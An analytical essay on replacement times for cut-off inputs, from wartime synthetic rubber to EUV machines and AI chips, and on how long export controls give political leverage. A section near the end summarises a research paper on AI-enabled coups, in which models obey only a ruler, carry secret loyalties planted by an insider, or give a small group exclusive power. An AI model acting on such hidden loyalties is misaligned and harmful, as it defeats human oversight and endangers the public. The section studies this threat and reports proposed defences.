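The clearest evidence comes from within the rubber programme, because the government made butadiene in two ways at once. Making it from alcohol was simpler and relied on known processes. All three big alcohol plants opened in 1943 and produced far more than their rated capacity. Standard Oil's method, which started from petroleum, was untested on a large scale. The three largest petroleum plants didn't begin production until 1944 and consistently fell short of their capacity. Up to June 1944 the alcohol plants supplied

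321,370 / 425,360 ≈ 76 per cent

of all the butadiene. This isn't a perfect experiment, because the petroleum plants also needed more equipment and competed with aviation fuel for materials. But the country, the war and the product were the same, and the familiar method was faster.

The other fast cases also relied on known methods. European companies already knew how to import liquefied gas, and Camba notes that Western companies had developed the techniques for separating rare earths decades earlier. These replacements mostly needed capital, permits and a buyer willing to pay more. SMIC had a harder task, but it also followed a known method, using foreign machines and Liang's experience.

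The Spey case shows that a technology should count as "known" only if people who know it will do the work or teach it. Rolls-Royce knew how to make the engine and handed over the machinery, but couldn't hand over a workforce with decades of experience. Camba describes how Tesla's Chinese suppliers learned its production methods, and how BYD and XPeng had matched Tesla on output and price by 2024. Electric cars are also complex, so complexity alone doesn't explain slow copying. Years of working alongside an experienced manufacturer can overcome much of the difficulty it creates.

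Olson's theory and the Gillis' conflict less than they seem to, because Olson explains why a cut-off often hurts less than people fear while the rival looks for a replacement, and the Gillis explain why finding one can take so long. Both apply to China's air force, which flew for decades with Russian engines and inferior domestic ones while its engineers were still learning. The Soviet bomb fits this pattern poorly, since the Soviet Union had to learn a great deal but needed only four years.

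### Why the forecasts went wrong

Forecasters often treat a first success as if volume production were close behind. When the first big butadiene plants were nearly complete, Time predicted more than a million tons of synthetic rubber in 1944. The United States used about 711,000 long tons of rubber of all kinds that year. Some commentators took a single phone, the Mate 60 Pro, as proof that export controls had failed, while the American commerce secretary said she had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips at scale. Forecasters could make the same mistake about Chinese EUV machines.

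Many forecasters also had an interest in the answer. Standard Oil favoured making synthetic rubber from petroleum because it wanted a postwar market for refinery by-products. Jones had nothing to gain personally, but he hated to waste public money, and in February 1941 his office claimed that the rubber stockpile would last three years. In 2022 the head of BASF, a German chemical company that used large amounts of gas, warned that suddenly losing Russian supplies could cause Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War. German output grew that year and shrank slightly the next, but he was talking about an immediate stop in the spring, and Germany had the summer to fill its gas stores. The Stimson Center reports that chip-industry managers doubt any chokepoint can last, but their companies lose sales because of export controls.

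Counting from the day of the cut-off makes replacement look quicker than it was, because some of the work was already done. Lynas had ore before Japan needed it, SMIC had most of a 7 nm process, and Spain and France had terminals for liquefied gas. A government that cuts off a rival without such a head start would be wrong to expect the rival to replace the input as quickly.

Estimates made in peacetime, by contrast, tend to be too long, because they assume ordinary budgets and permits. In 2022 Germany passed a law to speed up approval of gas terminals and spent billions of euros on expensive gas to fill its gas storage. Few planners would have predicted either a year earlier. Extra money can buy a second construction crew or the last available cargo of gas, but it does less to speed up trial and error. Mauro Gilli said the most common objection to his research was that a country with enough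 political will can find a way. He answered that some production techniques take a very long time to master, however much a country wants them.

Six cases are too few to show how often any of these errors occurs, and they aren't a random sample. People remember cut-offs that caused a crisis, but not programmes that governments quietly abandoned or inputs that buyers replaced easily. The forecasts aren't a random sample either. In 1945 some American scientists expected a Soviet bomb in three or four years, while the general who had run the Manhattan Project said it could take up to twenty, so American forecasting looks accurate or badly wrong depending on which forecast one quotes.

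## How do the replacement times compare, and what happens when one input stands in for another?

A rival laboratory can usually replace a secret algorithm within a year, while China will probably need about two decades to replace ASML's EUV machines. Most other inputs fall in between. A shortage can last longer than the replacement time in the table below if another necessary input takes even longer to obtain. It can also be milder if the rival uses a substitute or still gets part of its supply from abroad.

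The ranges come from the evidence already given for each input.

| Input and rival | Replacement time | Standard | Head start | Buffer | Who could cut it off | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines, China | 18–25 years | volume production at 5 nm or better | almost none in 2019 | no EUV machines, but many immersion ones | the Netherlands, under American pressure | low |
| Taiwan's chips, United States and allies | 5–7 years | the lost volume | fabs in Arizona; Samsung and Intel | installed chips, up to about 6 years | China, by war or blockade | medium |
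| High-bandwidth memory, China | unknown; CXMT is about 4 years behind | volume production of HBM3 | CXMT already makes ordinary memory | a stockpile | the United States and South Korea | low |
| A gigawatt of electricity, American developer | 2–5 years | full power at one site | equipment on order | none for a new site | state governments and regulators | fairly high |
| AI researchers | weeks or months to hire, 7–11 years to train | an experienced researcher | students and recent graduates | staff who stay | governments, by visas and exit permits | medium |
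| One algorithm, rival laboratory | up to 1 year | the method working in the rival's own model | about 7 months for DeepSeek | little | the developer, by secrecy | medium |
| A finished model | 4–7 months | similar test scores | varies | other models, within days | the developer | medium |
| Data | months, but longer for records of use | a comparable collection | copies already made | the same copies | website owners and product companies | low |

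Confidence in these replacement times is highest for electricity because many developers have recently bought turbines and connected sites. It is low for EUV machines because ASML is the only precedent.

### Two leverage windows

The United States stopped selling China its most advanced AI processors in October 2022, three years after China began its serious effort on EUV. That gives China a head start of 3 years towards making equivalent chips. The buffer depends on what the chips are for. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, developers have gone on using each generation of AI chips to train frontier models for roughly four years. A developer that needs the newest chips has no such buffer. Under the leverage-window rule, the shortest and longest windows are therefore

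18 − 3 − 4 = 11 years, and 25 − 3 − 0 = 22 years

If a first working chip were enough, the replacement time would be 9 to 11 years and the window 2 to 8.

The window doesn't depend on when China's effort became serious, as long as the replacement time and the head start use the same starting date. If the effort began in 2021 rather than 2019, both shrink by two years and the window stays the same.

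The window for an algorithm was about 4 months in DeepSeek's case. A laboratory with no head start might need the full 12 months. If the rumour about Anthropic is true, its window was about two weeks.

It is much more certain that chips take longer to replace than algorithms than exactly how long either takes. Even the shortest window for chips, 2 years to a first working one, is longer than the longest for an algorithm. The windows for algorithms vary more in proportion, with the longest about 24 times the shortest, compared with only twice for volume production of chips. In absolute terms, the uncertainty is greater for chips, at 11 years compared with less than one for algorithms.

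### The slowest step

A rival can work on several inputs at once, so it has to wait only as long as the slowest one takes:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Suppose a country needs 3 years to replace its logic chips, 2 for packaging and 6 for high-bandwidth memory (invented figures). It will have AI processors after 6 years, not 11, and paying extra to get the logic chips in 1 year wouldn't shorten the wait.

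Huawei has avoided this problem so far by drawing on a stockpile of memory. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, estimated that it had 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C processors. CXMT was then a year away from making such memory in reasonable volume. They also expected SMIC to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. If a fifth of those went into Ascend chips and each wafer gave 20 good ones (both figures are invented), SMIC would make 2.4 million logic chips a year. Each 910C contains two, so SMIC could supply 1.2 million processors a year, and the memory would run out after about 16 months. Huawei could not use more logic chips after that until CXMT could supply enough memory.

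The slowest-step rule also makes forecasts about single components misleading. Suppose that a machine needs five difficult parts, and that each has an 80 per cent chance of being ready by 2032. If the five chances are independent, the chance that all the parts are ready is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Each team can rightly expect to finish on time even though the machine will probably be late. The teams' chances aren't independent, since one funding decision may speed up every part, so the chance that they all finish on time is likely to be higher than a third. Still, good news about one part of a Chinese EUV machine should change the forecast for the whole machine only a little.

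The slowest step differs by country. An American developer may receive its chips before it has the electricity to run them. Patel and colleagues think China has plenty of power but too few good chips.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix against Nvidia's GB200

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses some of that power to make up for weaker chips. It links 384 Ascend 910C processors into one system, while Nvidia's closest equivalent, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 processors. The table measures computing power in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of calculations a second, using the 16-bit numbers common in training. CloudMatrix's electricity figure comes from heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. Nvidia's is that figure divided by 4.1, the ratio Patel and colleagues give.

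| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Total computing power | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Computing power per processor | 0.78 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops | 0.31 |
| Electricity | about 560 kW | about 137 kW | 4.1 |
| Electricity per petaflop | 1.9 kW | 0.76 kW | 2.5 |

Each Huawei processor has less than a third of the computing power of Nvidia's, but Huawei's system is faster because it uses over five times as many. It also has 3.6 times as much memory. The system takes up 16 racks and needs 6,912 optical transceivers to connect its processors, which makes it harder to build and maintain. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* says the system uses 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation as Nvidia's, slightly less than the table shows.

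The extra electricity costs surprisingly little. To match one GB200 system, Huawei needs about 230 processors, which draw 336 kW, or roughly 200 kW more than Nvidia's. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that adds

200 × 8,760 × $0.08 ≈ $140,000 a year

to the running cost of a system worth millions of dollars. Where power is plentiful, this is a good bargain.

A paper on CloudMatrix claims that the system also runs DeepSeek's R1 more efficiently than Nvidia's hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. But the paper measures efficiency as output per unit of computing power, which leaves out the additional processors and electricity CloudMatrix uses.

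The exchange works much less well on a larger scale. A gigawatt would run about 7,300 of Nvidia's systems, ignoring cooling, with some 526,000 processors. To match them, Huawei would need 4,380 CloudMatrix systems and about 2.5 GW. China could easily supply the other 1.5 GW, but Huawei would have more trouble finding the processors:

4,380 × 384 ≈ 1.68 million

That is more than four times the number in all the full-size super-nodes that Huawei says its customers have installed. At eight stacks each, the processors would also use 13.5 million stacks of memory, slightly more than the whole stockpile. Huawei is replacing a few good chips with many weaker ones, and all electricity does is make this affordable. The method uses more wafers and memory, which is a problem for a country that is short of them.

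Actual sites are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described Huawei's processor supply in 2025 as split among many companies and high in defects, both of which make large training runs harder. Even if each processor failed equally often, a run on 3.2 times as many processors would have 3.2 times as many failures.

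The comparison also depends on the number format. Developers can often run models with four-bit numbers, and with these Nvidia's GB200 system reaches 1,440 petaflops. If Huawei's system ran no faster with shorter numbers, almost five Huawei systems, drawing 2.7 MW in total, would be needed to match one GB200 system, which draws less than 0.14 MW.

Newer chips may increase the number of Huawei chips needed to replace each Nvidia chip. The Hudson Institute, another American think tank, says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. At that ratio, matching 100,000 Nvidia chips would take 1.7 million of Huawei's. Huawei has since moved up the release of some of its new chips, so the estimate of 17 may be too high.

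Distillation can also make up for some of the missing chips. But it requires continued access to someone else's model, so the rival then depends on that access instead, which is usually easier to replace than the chips.

### What a rival gains by reaching today's level

By the time a rival has replaced an input, the leader will have more of it. If the leader's supply is multiplied by g every year and the rival needs t years to reach the leader's present level, the rival will then have

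1 / gᵗ

of what the leader has. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total in use has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The last row of the table is an invented slower rate.

| Yearly growth | Leader's growth in five years | Rival's share of the leader's level |
|---|---|---|
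| 3.3-fold (total in use) | 391-fold | 0.3 per cent |
| 2.5-fold (new chips) | 98-fold | 1 per cent |
| 1.5-fold (invented) | 7.6-fold | 13 per cent |

The middle row applies to a rival trying to match the leader's yearly production. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. To reach the 2026 American level in five years, Huawei would have to multiply its output 50- to 100-fold, which means growing 2.2- to 2.5-fold every year. Even if it did, it would still produce only about 1 per cent as much as the United States if American output also grew 2.5-fold a year.

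To close the gap, a rival has to grow faster than the leader. If Huawei started at 2 per cent and tripled its output every year while American supply grew 2.5-fold, it would draw level after

ln 50 / ln (3 / 2.5) ≈ 21 years

Neither rate is likely to last that long. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, with about half of the growth coming from better chips and half from more chips, while their power needs had doubled every year. At that rate, a site that draws 1 GW would draw 32 GW five years later. Given the waits for turbines, the leader will probably slow down, and the rival's share would then be closer to the last row.

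A country's models can also be closer to the frontier than its share of computing power suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only about seven months. One reason is that the leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A rival can therefore compete with a single American laboratory without matching the computing power of the whole United States.

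So how much the rival gains depends on what it wants to do. With today's level of supply, it could train today's best models, and probably better ones, because algorithms will have improved by then. If it wants to run as many AI systems as the leader, reaching today's level in five years would leave it about as far behind as it is now.

### Older, rented and smuggled chips

Since 2022 China has been short of advanced American chips but has never been without them. It has bought older or weaker models legally, rented chips in other countries and obtained others through smuggling. The 11-to-22-year window is therefore a period of shortage, and during much of it the number of chips Chinese developers have may still grow each year.

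Nvidia's H200, released in March 2024, is two generations old. In January 2026 the US government began considering applications to sell it to China case by case, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Exports to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, each shipment needed independent testing in the United States, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company was thought to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

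Beijing then let in very few H200s. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. Three days later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies had ordered few, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

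The chips in Hong Kong would be a substantial buffer. Analysts usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, and the H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total, 2.7 and 2.8 million, one from counting chips and the other from counting the work they do. The Hong Kong chips would add another 600,000, or more than a fifth. But if chips remain useful for frontier training for four years after release, the H200 will be useful for it only until about 2028. After that, it would mostly run existing models.

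It is disputed whether such sales slow China's own effort. Camba argues that weaker American chips keep Chinese companies tied to American hardware and software, which delays an independent alternative. President Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only older chips, but similarly warned that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026)).

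Sales of the H200 probably take few customers from Huawei now, because Huawei can't meet demand. They may do more to slow the development of Chinese software, because engineers who work on Nvidia's chips don't find and fix the faults in Huawei's. Beijing evidently takes the risk seriously. It has left a fifth of a national supply in warehouses while the price of an H200 server on the mainland tripled in a year. It has also told companies to use the H200 for training and Chinese chips for running models, according to a report cited by CNA. That would protect Huawei's market where its chips are most competitive.

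Rented chips are a much weaker buffer, because the customer keeps nothing when access ends. The US government used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In mid-November 2026, the government issued a rule requiring a licence to send advanced American chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

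The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That suggests a large rental market, although Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips. So a Chinese developer that relied on rented chips could lose most of its supply in three months, while one that owned the same chips in China could use them for years.

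Smuggled chips do stay in the country, but nobody knows how many there are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Camba cites a much lower share, 6 to 10 per cent, partly because it is based on a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone. If Epoch AI's median is right, China's share of the world's AI computing power is closer to 7 or 8 per cent than to 5.

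All three sources make existing stocks last longer. If a rival has a stock S, uses D each year and still receives I, its buffer is

S / (D − I)

A stock that would last two years without new supplies lasts four if half of the yearly need still arrives, and eight if three-quarters does. A small leak therefore delays the shortage only slightly, but one that covers most of the need can delay it for longer than the original stock would have lasted. If the leak covers the whole need, there is no shortage.

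Under the leverage-window rule, partial access shortens the window by the years it adds to the buffer and lengthens it by the years it adds to the replacement time. If sales of older chips give China two more years of buffer but delay its own chip industry by one year, the window becomes a year shorter. If the delay is three years, the window becomes a year longer. The shortage begins two years later in both cases. Nobody has measured the delay, so it isn't clear whether the sales make American control more or less durable.

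## How long can control of an input be turned into political advantage?

Control of an input is useful only if the holder can secure a political gain before the leverage window closes. The time this takes, the conversion time, depends mostly on what the holder wants. A threat can win a concession within weeks, but equipping an army with new weapons takes years. A window of a few months is therefore too short for many purposes, though it might be long enough for a small group to seize power in its own country.

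The gain also has to last after the rival has its own supply. A new government can remain in place after that point, whereas a price advantage usually disappears. The conversion times in the table are rough judgements, because nobody has measured them.

| Use of control | Conversion time | With a window of a few months | With a window of 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining by threat | weeks to months | small concessions | larger ones, if the threat is believable |
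| Slowing a rival | none | a delay of months | a delay of years |
| Military or economic lead | years, but less for software | usually too short | long enough |
| Taking or keeping power at home | days to months | possibly long enough | long enough |

### Bargaining, slowing a rival and getting ahead

Bargaining is quick because the holder only has to make a threat. A rival has reason to give in if the concession would cost less than the expected harm from a cut-off:

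C < p × h × w

Here C is the cost of the concession, p is the chance the holder carries out the threat, h is the yearly harm and w is the window in years. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cut-off would cost the rival $10 billion a year for five years and the rival sees a 50 per cent chance of one. The holder could then demand up to $25 billion in concessions. With one year of the window left, it could demand only $5 billion, so it should bargain early.

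China turned its control of rare earths into political advantage in 2025. On 29 September, the United States extended its chip controls to foreign affiliates of restricted companies, and ten days later Beijing announced new licensing rules for rare earths. By the end of October, the two governments had agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Camba points out that Beijing obtained a pause in the American rule but also gave Western governments another reason to pay for their own mines and refineries. He thinks the projects now under way could greatly weaken China's position by the early 2030s.

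A holder that only wants to slow its rival needs no time to turn control into advantage, because the delay is the advantage. A more lasting advantage depends on how the holder uses the delay. One proposal is to build meters into AI chips so that governments can check how much computing power developers use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such meters, and another 4 years to get them into enough data centres.

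That gives a conversion time of 5½ to 8 years. China may need 11 to 22 years to produce equivalent chips in volume, which is long enough, but it may need only 2 to 8 years to make a first working chip, which might not be. The plan also requires the rival to keep buying metered chips, so a government that bans all exports can't use its control this way.

A military lead usually takes longer to build. A major American weapons programme typically needs about a decade to deliver its first equipment, and soldiers then have to train with it. Software is an exception because a government could use a new model to attack an enemy's computers within days. Abiri accepts that a year of superiority in AI might be valuable if it let a country protect its infrastructure, set technical standards or make a breakthrough in defence. But he expects rivals to have much the same capabilities within months, which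 would leave too little time for most of this.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and gained surprisingly little from it. It tested its first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949.

American forecasts of when the Soviets would have a bomb had ranged from three or four years to twenty, and they didn't become more accurate as the date approached. In July 1949 the CIA thought that mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. It repeated this estimate on 20 September, three weeks after a Soviet test that its analysts evidently didn't know about. The holder of an input may therefore have no idea how much longer its control will last.

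The bomb was a poor bargaining tool. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped it would make the Soviet government more cooperative at a conference in London in September 1945. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb instead, and the conference ended without agreement. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority had control of atomic energy everywhere, but the Soviet Union refused.

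In February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and in June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted until May 1949, by which time the Western airlift had shown that it wasn't working.

One reason for the poor results was that the United States had very few bombs, and its monopoly ended before it had built enough to win a war. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that it had 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A team of 39 people needed about two days to assemble one. The stockpile reached roughly 170 in 1949, just as the monopoly was ending. In May of that year, an American military committee concluded that bombing 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself force a surrender.

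Another reason was that few Americans wanted to use the bomb again. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and others suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted, but Truman didn't want such a war, and Stalin seems to have understood that the United States was unlikely to start one. The historian David Holloway argues that the bomb even made Stalin less cooperative, because he didn't want to look frightened.

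The United States may have gained more than these failures suggest. The bomb probably made Stalin more cautious about starting a war, and it made American protection more attractive to the Western European countries that joined NATO in April 1949. Nobody can be sure what would have happened without the bomb. The American lead also lasted longer than the monopoly. In 1950 the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs, while the United States had about 300.

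### Could a few months be enough for a coup?

Four years may have been too short to gain much from the bomb, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group might need much less time with advanced AI. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the government running. If AI systems could do enough of this work, the plotters would need to persuade fewer people.

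The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty that would remain hidden as governments and armies adopted the models. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design.

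Replacement time limits exclusive access more than any other route to political advantage. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months, so other people would soon have similar systems. But a successful coup can be over in days, and the plotters need their lead only until they control the state, because they could then stop opponents from catching up by taking their chips or cutting off their electricity.

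A lead of a few months could also become more important. If AI systems take over most AI research, as the paper predicts, progress may become much faster. A developer only a few months ahead could then have far more capable systems than its rivals.

Secret loyalties depend even less on a lasting lead. An army that adopted a compromised model might keep using it for years after better models appeared, and the hidden loyalty would remain a danger throughout.

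A few months might not be enough. Armed forces still consist mostly of people, and the plotters would need time to build robots or other weapons that could replace them. The plotters might also fail to persuade soldiers or break into military computers, however good their AI was. Nobody has attempted such a coup, so any estimate of its conversion time is speculative.

Even so, the atomic monopoly is only partly reassuring. American leaders needed many people's help to use the bomb for political gain, and most of those people didn't want another war. AI might remove the need for that help. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers check models for secret loyalties and give several institutions access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself.

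### How durable are chip controls?

Camba argues that American chip controls will last much longer than China's leverage over rare earths. Rare earths don't change from year to year, so China's threat weakens as soon as other countries can refine enough of them. Chips keep improving, so a Chinese company that learns to make today's best chip will still lack the next one. He adds that when Chinese companies buy the weaker American chips they are allowed, they help pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead.

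The part of Camba's argument about Chinese purchases has become less convincing since he wrote it in January 2026, because Beijing has let in very few of Nvidia's H200 chips. Chip designers also have enough demand elsewhere to pay for their research. But his main point, that the target keeps moving, doesn't depend on sales to China.

Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, are more pessimistic. They studied CoCom (1949–1994), a committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc. They found that its members had trouble keeping the controls narrow, stopping leaks and agreeing with one another.

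The controls grew partly because civilian technology was hard to separate from military technology, and partly because politicians could attack any short list as too weak. In the 1980s the American Defense Department still insisted on restricting personal computers that were on sale almost everywhere. Chip controls have grown too. In October 2023 the United States extended its licensing rules to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment. Longer lists are harder to enforce, and allies lose more business by following them.

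The Soviet Union evaded many of the CoCom controls. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were trying to obtain foreign technology. The Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg illegally sold Soviet buyers machines that helped a shipyard make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba at first refused, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet efforts to acquire technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years a decade later.

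The controls probably still had some effect. An American official who had run them estimated in 1978 that they contributed to a lead of about two to five years in electronics. But Lind and Mastanduno think that the Soviet economy did more than the controls to preserve the Western lead. Soviet managers had quotas to meet and little reason to experiment with new equipment. Managers at one chemical plant made British exporters expand the instruction "open valve A" to say which hands to use and how many times to turn the valve. Chinese companies are much better at learning from foreign technology than Soviet companies were.

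CoCom also caused serious disputes between allies. When Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that applied to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions. Their countries did at most a tenth of their trade with the Warsaw Pact, whereas China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A similar dispute over China would therefore cost the allies much more.

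Some of the evidence in *Hard Then, Harder Now* overstates China's progress. For example, it says SMIC makes 5 nm chips, although even SMIC's newest process falls well short of 5 nm density. But the paper's conclusion doesn't require China to match the frontier. The Soviet Union was a dangerous military rival for decades even though its technology was usually worse than America's.

Part of the disagreement is about the standard China has to meet. Camba is probably right about developers who want to train the best models, since they need chips that keep pace with the frontier. Lind and Mastanduno's argument is stronger for weapons and surveillance systems, many of which work well enough with older chips. Both sides agree that the controls depend on allied governments, but Camba expects that if their cooperation broke down, China would recover only partly and temporarily.

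Governments also depend on the companies that make the input. A supplier that earns a lot from the rival will ask for exemptions and sell whatever the law still permits. The United States gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to keep equipping their factories in China. Foreign companies may also redesign their products to avoid American parts and the rules that come with them. American satellite controls encouraged manufacturers to do this, and American companies' share of the world market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005.

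ASML would find such a redesign difficult because it makes its EUV light sources in California. It also has less to lose in China than before. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29 per cent in 2025. The AI boom may make controls easier to keep in place, because a supplier with plenty of other customers has less reason to resist them.

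Abiri is sceptical that hardware controls can preserve a lead in AI models. He points out that DeepSeek competed with American laboratories while using Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with export rules. This is good evidence that a lead in models can be brief, but much weaker evidence that control of chips is brief, because DeepSeek was still using an American chip made in Taiwan.

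### Why using control shortens it

Cutting off a rival's supply creates customers for its own toolmakers and gives its government a reason to fund them, so it may shorten the replacement time even as it causes a shortage.

Suppose that a rival would take 25 years to replace a machine if it could keep importing it, but only 15 if the holder cut it off now. Its stocks and installed machines would last 4 years (all invented figures). If it works at a steady pace and the holder waits t years before the cut-off, the leverage window will be

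15 × (1 − t/25) − 4

years. An immediate cut-off gives a window of 11 years. Waiting ten years reduces it to 5, and after about 18 years there is no window left.

An immediate cut-off also makes the rival independent after 15 years rather than 25. The holder causes an 11-year shortage but gives up ten years in which it could have threatened a cut-off. This backfires if the holder needs the threat in those later years more than it needs the shortage now.

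Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, see a serious risk that export controls will weaken a deterrent against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If China captured TSMC's fabs, it would still need Dutch machines, German optics, Japanese chemicals and American design software to run them. They argue that this dependence makes an invasion less attractive, and that export controls reduce it by pushing China to replace each input. They would restrict only technology with direct military uses and state clearly what China would have to do to get the restrictions lifted.

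They admit that their argument assumes the risk of war is spread over a long period. Someone who expects the greatest danger in the next few years might reasonably prefer to slow China now. They also say that controls gain time only if governments enforce them consistently, and the United States has repeatedly tightened and relaxed its own.

Leaving a threat unused doesn't stop a rival from preparing for it. China began its national chip fund and *Made in China 2025* years before the United States restricted Huawei or the Netherlands blocked the first EUV sale to China. The cut-offs probably made these programmes more urgent, but China would have continued with them anyway.

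### The MATCH Act

The US Congress is deciding whether to restrict immersion DUV machines much more tightly, before China can make enough of its own. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the MATCH Act would ban their sale to any customer in China. It would also name five Chinese companies, including SMIC, CXMT and Huawei, whose factories would need licences for equipment, spare parts and servicing. The Commerce Department would normally refuse these licences.

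Under the bill, allied governments would have 150 days to adopt similar rules, and Zhang reports that they could get up to 90 more. If they didn't comply, the United States would apply its own restrictions to their companies. In early December 2026 Congress was considering attaching the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

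Supporters of the MATCH Act want to close a gap in the existing chip controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that American toolmakers can't service equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can. Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines by one estimate, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, and SMIC uses some of them to make Huawei's AI chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the bill "critical" to American and allied dominance in chipmaking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

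*Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous lithography specialist @lithos_graphein (2026), describes a widespread belief in Washington that the United States must act before Chinese machines make the controls useless.

If the bill became law at the end of 2026 and the allies used the full 240 days, the restrictions would start in late August 2027. UBS expects China to mass-produce immersion machines between 2028 and 2031, at most about four years after the restrictions start. Infobae's *Un experto aseguró que China está 15 años atrasada en la tecnología* (2026) reports that UBS also expects shortcomings in performance and output to limit the machines' use abroad. Low and colleagues expect large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese machines to start between 2032 and 2038, roughly 5 to 11 years after the restrictions would begin.

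The buffer depends on whether foreign companies can still service the machines China already has. With servicing, the machines could run for many years, so a sales ban alone would stop Chinese fabs from expanding but do little to reduce their current output. If servicing ended and the machines began to fail after a year (an assumption for illustration), UBS's dates would give a window of up to 3 years, and Low and colleagues' dates would give one of 4 to 10 years. A servicing ban would therefore do more immediate damage than a sales ban.

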